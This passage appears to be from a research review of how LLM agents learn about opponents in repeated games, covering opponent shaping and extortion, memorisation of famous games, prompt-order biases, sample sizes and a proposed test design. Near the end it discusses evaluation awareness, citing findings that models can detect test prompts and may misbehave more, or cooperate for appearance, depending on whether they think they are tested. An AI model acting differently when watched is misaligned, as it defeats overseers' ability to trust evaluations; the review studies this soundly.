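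Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues:

| Agent facing an ordinary learner | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then alternates between outright defection and a strategy close to *extortion*, which rewards the opponent for cooperating but gives the agent most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies in 2012. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy keeps the agent's gain over mutual defection at three times the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round and the agent 3.73.

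The learner that faced M-FOS did worse than this kind of extortion allows. It could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, but it averaged −2.14 because M-FOS kept changing its strategy before the learner had adapted.

### ShapeLLM

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose strategies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) combined the two into a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over between episodes. Most language models have no such memory, so *ShapeLLM*, the method Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi present in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), puts the information into the prompt.

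Both players are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and both are trained with reinforcement learning. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after every episode to maximise its payoff per episode. The shaper updates its weights only after the whole trial, to maximise its total payoff over all 100 rounds. Both prompts contain the rules and the previous round's moves. The shaper's prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred during the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts are its only record of how the opponent has changed.

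The prisoner's dilemma here pays a lone defector 4 instead of 5. In chicken, two players who both go straight get −5 each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other 3, and if both swerve they get 2 each. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together pays 4 each and hunting hare together 1 each, while a lone stag hunter gets 0 and its partner 3. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays the shaper 6 instead of 3. After training, each pair played 100 games:

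| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent learned to cooperate with a player that almost always defected. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. The payoffs come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the opponent would have continued to cooperate if it had kept learning.

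Shaping can also benefit the opponent, as the two cooperative games show. In the stag hunt, both players ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs without a shaper, but consistently learned to hunt stag with one. The cooperative prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because the opponent can still gain a point in any round by defecting. The opponent still cooperated, which suggests that the shaper had made defection lead to lower payoffs in later rounds.

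Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, so that it initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against all three versions. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50. All of these opponents were the same model with the same learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that ShapeLLM can influence other kinds of learner.

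The researchers also tested whether the extra information in the prompt was enough to shape an opponent, by giving an ordinary learner the outcome counts for the current episode only. It did no better than before in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In chicken, it averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but starting habits had decided this result rather than shaping. When the researchers changed the letters for the opponent's actions, the learner earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. ShapeLLM earned 2.99 against an opponent with those same letters.

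This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because the researchers tuned the shaper's training settings for each game but kept the ordinary settings for the better-informed learner. In matching pennies, they also cut the ordinary learners' learning rate to a tenth because those learners had settled on predictable play. Some of the shaper's success in that game may therefore come from facing a slow learner.

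### From extortion to cooperation

Shaping agents that extort ordinary learners can end up cooperating with each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the more profitable choice for its opponent, so when two extorting agents train against each other, each has an incentive to cooperate more, and both gradually become cooperative.

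The agents must also train against ordinary learners. In a group of only shaping agents, no agent observes how its actions affect an opponent's learning, and the group remains stuck in mutual defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the separate ordinary learners. Their agents are small recurrent networks that see the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player, whose five cooperation probabilities (one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round) are random. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces and must infer this from the opponent's moves.

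One of their two training methods, *predictive policy improvement*, builds play on prediction:

1. A network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward from 200,000 games between random memory-one players.
2. During a game, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action. The average simulated payoff is Q̂(h, a), where h is the history and a the action.
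3. The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to p(a | h) × exp(βQ̂(h, a)), where p(a | h) is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do.
4. After 20,000 games, the researchers retrain the network on all games so far, including the new ones, and return to step 2. They repeat this 30 times.

Each repetition changes the agent's play only slightly, because β is 0.01. Suppose the network gives cooperation and defection equal probability, and cooperation earns 10 points more in the simulations. The odds of cooperating then rise by a factor of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, which raises the probability from 50% to 52.5%. The next network learns from games played with the new probabilities, so small changes can build up.

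Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against memory-one players, and it learned to find the best response to each within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which still adapted within each game, by leading it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

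An agent that adapts within a game can therefore be exploited, but its adaptation also gives its opponent a reason not to defect, because defecting only teaches the agent to defect as well.

Two ablations, experiments that remove part of the set-up, support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave agents the exact cooperation probabilities of each memory-one player and a blank label for other learning agents. The agents no longer had to infer whom they were facing, and learning agents ended up defecting against each other. In the second, the researchers removed the memory-one players, and the learning agents again defected against each other. For predictive policy improvement, this ablation also replaced the games in step 1 with random moves, so two things changed at once. But agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use step 1, also defected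 without the memory-one players.

The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorting agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make large language models cooperative, since these models already adapt in context and train on varied data, but their study tested only small networks in one game. ShapeLLM used language models, but their weights changed during training, so neither study shows whether one language model can shape another's in-context adaptation when both have fixed weights.

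### Detecting shaping in a test

An agent that beats a learning opponent has not necessarily influenced how that opponent learns. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find a new learning rule, DUOS, which relies only on the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observes. In the Coin Game, DUOS earned 0.230 per step against an ordinary learner, which lost 0.216. But the rule found in that game was almost identical to a standard one that is not designed to influence the opponent.

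The same researchers ran a better test in the prisoner's dilemma, using 50 matches of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner facing DUOS came to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS had changed its play during the original matches.

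This control can miss shaping by a fixed strategy, since an opponent can learn to cooperate with an extortion strategy that never changes. Meulemans and colleagues froze the final strategy of a LOLA agent that looked 20 learning steps ahead and trained a new ordinary learner against it. The learner still gave in to extortion.

An experimenter should therefore also stop the opponent from learning. This means freezing a reinforcement learner's weights between episodes, or removing earlier rounds from the prompt of a language model that adapts in context. An agent that gives up points early to influence its opponent should then get nothing in return. If the agent still earns as much as before, it was probably exploiting the opponent's existing habits.

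The opponent's learning speed matters too. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and immediately play the best response to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against this opponent and −0.51 against the ordinary learner. It could still extort the faster opponent but could no longer profit from the delay before the opponent adjusted.

A test can also be too short to show the benefit of shaping. Suppose the row player in Powers and Shoham's game has chosen Down 100 times against fictitious play and then switches to Up for good. The column player takes about 50 rounds to respond by switching to Right, and in each of those rounds the row player earns 1 point less than it would have by staying with Down. After that it earns 1 point more per round, so it breaks even about 100 rounds after it switched to Up. If the test ends sooner, shaping lowers the row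 player's total score.

How far ahead an agent looks can also change the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other, and both scored badly.

A high score for the agent also doesn't show whether the opponent gained or lost. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA and M-FOS both scored well above −1.98, the average for two ordinary learners. But LOLA raised the opposing learner's payoff to −1.52, while M-FOS lowered it to −2.14. To distinguish mutual gain from manipulation at the opponent's expense, experimenters have to report the opponent's payoff and compare it with what the same opponent earns against an ordinary learner.

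The conclusion can depend on the comparison chosen. An opponent that earns 1.91 per round under extortion does better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation. An assessment of DUOS would also depend heavily on its opponent. DUOS earned 3.96 per round against an ordinary learner, which earned 0.90, but when copies of DUOS played each other, each earned 2.93.

Unequal treatment can still leave the opponent better off. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Their agents got ordinary learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. These learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time attacking each other.

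## Whether the scores measure opponent modelling

A model may raise its score or change strategy at the right time without modelling its opponent. It may have memorised the game from its training text, the prompt may favour the right action, or the experimenter may have run too few matches to rule out luck. Even a sound result may apply only to the game tested.

### Recall of famous games

Language models have read countless explanations of rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, so they might play well by following familiar advice. One check is to change the game until that advice fails. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with both games:

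| Game | Labels changed | Payoffs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 16 rounds | The options become "stag" and "hare" | The payoffs become those of a stag hunt |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 24 rounds | Scissors beats rock, rock beats paper, paper beats scissors | Rock against paper is worth 3 points instead of 1 |

Another version of each game combined both changes. The prompt always stated the rules of the version being played. The models played against copies of themselves and several simple programs. Each pairing played five games, or two when the model chose its moves by majority vote among several answers.

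The clearest results come from rock-paper-scissors against a program that repeats a fixed pattern. The best possible score is 24, and a player that moves at random averages 0.

| Model | Direct prompt: usual rules, reversed rules | Step-by-step prompt: usual rules, reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0, −4.4 | 3.8, −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.6, −12.4 | 19.6, 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 19.6, 2.2 | 21.0, 8.8 |
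| Claude 4 | 18.2, −2.6 | 19.6, 15.8 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 19.2, −7.2 | 19.8, 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8, −7.4 | 12.4, −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8, −7.4 | 19.0, −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8, −12.4 | −1.0, −6.2 |

Only Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 kept most of their score under the reversed rules, and only when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

A player that predicts every move correctly but replies by the usual rules would lose every round and score −24. Claude 3.5 came close, with −20.5, when it reasoned step by step and the experimenters took the majority of five answers. It may have found the program's pattern but replied from memory of the usual rules. A player that happened to cycle through the moves in step with the program could also lose that often, so only a forecast of the program's moves would show whether the model had found the pattern.

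Changing the payoffs lowered performance less here. Against a program that cycles through all three moves, perfect play earns 40 points with the larger stakes, and Claude 3.7 averaged about 35 with either prompt.

The prisoner's dilemma results are weaker evidence of opponent modelling. Constant defection is the best response to all four programs. These include one that Georgousis and colleagues call tit-for-tat, which plays the best single-round reply to the other player's last move. A model that remembers only that defection is the rational choice would therefore do as well as one that studied its opponent.

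With the original payoffs, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated with their own copies in every round and scored 64 points. The same moves earn 96 points with the stag hunt payoffs, which is what these models typically scored. Georgousis and colleagues take this score as sensitivity to the new incentives, but the models could have reached it without responding to the change.

A partner that alternates between the two options is a better test. In the stag hunt, matching its moves earns 64 points, and constant defection earns 48. No model averaged more than 58 with any prompt. Mistral Large averaged exactly 40 in two conditions, the score a player gets by copying this partner's previous move.

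The effect of changing only the names is harder to establish, because two sets of printed results appear to be swapped. The results labelled as changing only the names include scores of 96 for pairs that always cooperated, which is possible only with the stag hunt payoffs. If the two sets are swapped back, new names made little difference to most models. The main exception was Mistral Large, whose score against copies of itself fell from about 60 to between 39 and 53 with the direct prompt.

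Georgousis and colleagues also report the round in which a model "comprehends" its opponent, defined as the first round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it meets this criterion from round 1 even if it understands nothing about its opponent.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models for recall. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf added a version in which a player who refuses gets 40 points, and so should refuse anything lower. Every model saw the same series of offers. Only a version of DeepSeek R1 refused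 all those below 40, and it was the only one of the 12 models trained to reason. Qwen3-32B began refusing offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human habit better than the new payoffs.

There is also evidence that a model can still play well when it no longer recognises the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tests with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. One disguise sharply reduced how often the models named the game in their reasoning, but only some of them, including GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B, played worse. A model may recognise a game without naming it, so the naming rates are minimum estimates of recognition.

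Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain the results of their prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because the models played unfamiliar opponents, had distinct styles and gave reasons that fitted the situation. The first two points are weak, because a player who has memorised grim trigger can use it against any opponent, and models with different training may have settled on different memorised rules.

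Newly generated games are a stronger remedy. In the new card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could score. Recall of particular games can hardly explain that result. But each match was a single deal, so the result is evidence of general skill, not of learning about an opponent.

### Labels, formats and settings

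Small changes to a prompt can change a model's choices even when they carry no information about the game. The letter preference that Sobotka and colleagues found is one example. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports another, in a task where a player learns by experience which decks of cards pay best. The model strongly favoured certain letters in its first choice, before it had any results to learn from. Shuffling the decks reduced this bias but did not remove it.

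Bin Tareaf measured such effects in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and other games by changing one thing at a time. These are some of the largest changes in cooperation:

| Change | Model | Change in cooperation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the two actions in the opposite order | Qwen3-14B | −58 |
| Lists the two actions in the opposite order | Llama 3.1 8B | −40 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Qwen3-8B | −99 |

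Changes to the content or settings, such as a selfish persona, a shorter memory or a lower temperature (which makes a model's choices less random), had a statistically clear effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes of layout, which presented the same information differently, had a clear effect in only 8 of 71. But an experimenter can't know in advance which model will react to which detail.

A bias of this size can be mistaken for a strategy. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of repeated games with messages, the options were always A and B, in that order, and A was the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that tended to choose the letter A regardless of the payoffs would have looked cooperative. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the main experiment with the labels or the order reversed.

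Other researchers built in controls, such as the changing letters and shuffled options in Affonso's prompts. Sobotka and colleagues' main findings held when they reran tests with other labels and prompt orders, and when they presented the repeated games as financial decisions.

Averaging over both orders of the options removes the order bias from the overall cooperation rate, but it can hide how the model chooses. A model that always picks the first option would appear to cooperate half the time, as would one that chooses at random. Experimenters should also report the results for each order.

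Shared quirks can look like coordination. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 copies of a model met in pairs and tried to agree on a name from a list of ten, and they usually settled on one quickly. When each copy saw the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Part of the original speed had come from seeing the names in the same order, not from learning what the others chose.

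The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier benchmark by the same team. They found that their program had recorded a default move whenever it couldn't read an answer, and that one striking result about framing came from a zero that the analysis had silently inserted. Default moves are especially likely to affect the scores of models that reason at length, because these models may run out of tokens before they state a move. If the default is "cooperate", such a model will look cooperative even though it never stated a move.

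The amount of history in the prompt limits what a model can learn, so *CHBench* (2025) compares prompts containing the last ten rounds with prompts containing every round. The hide-and-seek experiments showed that the form of the required answer can also change the payoff. A score therefore depends on the prompt, memory and settings as well as the model.

### How many matches are enough

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, a player scores 1 or −1 each round. A player that chooses at random averages 0 per round, with a variance of 1. Variances of independent rounds add, so the total score over a 50-round match has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.1 points.

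Over 20 matches, the average has a standard error of 7.1/√20 ≈ 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 3.1 points, either side. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned model won 2.3 points per match as seeker against their most sophisticated program, which by this standard is compatible with no advantage. Its improvement from −13.5 points is far too large to be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 192 matches.

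It is tempting to treat 20 matches of 50 rounds as 1,000 observations. For a random player this gives the same interval, because its rounds really are independent. A learning agent's rounds are not. If it identifies the opponent's rule early it may win most of the remaining rounds, and if it settles on a wrong rule it may lose most of them. Let n be the number of rounds, σ² the variance of one round and ρ the average correlation between two rounds of the same match. The variance of the match total is then

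nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 50 rounds per match and a correlation of only 0.1 between rounds in the same match, the variance is 5.9 times as large as for independent rounds. The 95% interval over 20 matches widens from ±3.1 to about ±7.5 points. Adding rounds to each match can't fix this, so the match has to be the unit of analysis.

In an extreme case from Georgousis and colleagues' stag hunt results, a version of Claude 3.5 averaged 66 points over two games against one program, with a standard deviation of 42.4. Those figures imply that it scored 96 in one game and 36 in the other. The games contain 32 rounds in total, but they are closer to two observations than 32 of whether the players ended up coordinating.

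Win rates also need large samples. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) reports a test of inexpensive models and conventional programs on a new strategy game. One program beat another in 65% of 200 games, and the 95% interval still ran from 58% to 71%.

Running more matches with one model reduces the uncertainty about how that model plays, but not about how other models play. Sohail and colleagues compared 188 artificial GPT-5 participants with 184 people. The people differ in how they think, but the artificial participants all share the same weights, so their results show how consistently GPT-5 plays without showing how many other models play the same way.

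In Bin Tareaf's data, five of the 12 models cooperated in every round of all their standard prisoner's dilemma games, and one never cooperated. The standard deviation of cooperation rates between models was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we treat the 12 models as a random sample, their average cooperation rate has a standard error of 0.36/√12 ≈ 0.10, however many games each model plays.

The 12 models are not a random sample either, since seven belong to the Qwen family. Affonso makes a related objection to earlier studies, which typically tested three to seven models from one or two companies. If all the cooperative models come from the same company, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the company's training methods.

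### From one game to other situations

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They asked, among other things, why a model might cooperate more with a copy of itself. It might favour its own kind, or it might reason that a player who thinks alike will make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the other player probably will too.

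They separated these explanations by varying whether the other player was a copy of the model and whether its decisions tended to match the model's own. The model cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions matched its own as it did with a copy. What looked like self-recognition therefore depended on the model inferring that the other player's policy was similar to its own, not on whether that player was a copy.

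*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also finds that signs of similarity can lead models to cooperate. In one version of its method, both players answer a set of questions before the game. The model then reads the other player's answers and reasoning, and rates from 0 to 100 how similar they are to its own decision-making.

When two copies of the same agent cooperate throughout a repeated game, they may have assumed from the start that they think alike. That assumption is a form of opponent modelling, but an agent can make it before the first move, so such matches are poor evidence that either agent learned from the other's moves.

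Cuhel and colleagues also tried to predict how a model would behave in cases they had held back. Using only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method achieved an average R² of 0.51, explaining about half of the variation. Its typical error was 70% (√0.49) as large as the error from always guessing the average. In the best case, R² was 0.70 and the error was 55% as large. This is useful for so few scenarios, but it concerns transfer from some game-theoretic decisions to others.

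In the same study, identical instructions to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. The families also differed in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner. These differences are a reason to be cautious about simple extrapolation.

Negotiation involves things a payoff table leaves out, such as persuasion, private information and a choice of what to offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. None of the studies discussed so far compares how the same models adapt in repeated games and in negotiation. Even within a single game, skill against some opponents need not carry over to others, since rankings changed with the opponent pool.

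A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance above 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved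 more often in some scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model later doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Examining the model's internal activity may help. In one prisoner's dilemma game, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube repeatedly detected words such as "strategy" and "some players" in a model's internal activity, which suggests that it had identified the situation as an economic game. However, a model can identify a game without recognising that it is being tested, and nobody has shown that identifying the game changed how this model played.

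These experiments mostly concern safety, where a model may have learned which behaviour testers want to see. A rock-paper-scissors score seems less vulnerable to this, since a model that knows it is being tested still has to work out the opponent's next move. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is more vulnerable, because a model could cooperate to make a good impression.

### A test that meets all four objections

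The following design uses a game with three actions arranged in a circle, in which each action beats the one before it. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a match lasts 100 rounds. Each of the three opponents follows its own rule in 80% of rounds and takes each of the other two actions in 10%. The first opponent's rule is to repeat its last action, the second's is to move one step forward on the circle, and the third's is to move one step back.

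All three opponents play each action a third of the time in the long run, so counting their moves is useless. A player that knows the opponent's rule earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points per round. A player that always gives the same reply to the opponent's last move averages 0 across the three opponents. If its reply also depends, by a fixed rule, on whether it just won, drew or lost, it can average at most about 0.14. An agent has to use more of the history to earn much more than that. Two or three rounds are typically enough to tell any two of the opponents apart.

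The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. **Remove familiar cues.** For each match, a program draws new, meaningless names for the actions and decides which beats which. Each model also plays a second set of matches with the names rock, paper and scissors and the rules reversed. A lower score in the second set measures the pull of memory.
2. **Balance the interface.** The program varies the order of the options and the layout of the history equally across the three opponents. The full history stays in the prompt. The program records unreadable answers as unreadable and never replaces them with a move.
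3. **Measure the forecasts separately.** After the match, the experimenter shows the recorded rounds to a fresh copy of the model and asks for the probability of each next move. This way, the question can't influence play. The forecasts should beat a constant forecast of one third, and they should get worse when the record comes from a different opponent.
4. **Count matches.** Each model plays 30 matches against each opponent, 90 in all. Random play has a standard deviation of about 8.2 points per match. Even if the real spread is three times as large, the 95% interval for the average is only about 5 points either side. That is enough to distinguish a score of 30 from the 14 that the best fixed rule could earn. The experimenter publishes the analysis plan beforehand and tests at least 12 models from several companies.
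5. **Test transfer.** The same models buy goods repeatedly from two scripted sellers. One lowers its price when the buyer refuses the first offer, while the other withdraws the offer. A buyer that adapts should learn to refuse the first seller's opening price and accept the second's. Half of the prompts present this as an experiment, and the other half as ordinary purchasing work.

Finally, the experimenter correlates the models' scores in the game with their gains as buyers. With 12 models, the correlation must exceed about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The experimenter also compares results under the two kinds of prompt, because a model that adapts only when the prompt announces an experiment would be a poor choice for the purchasing job.
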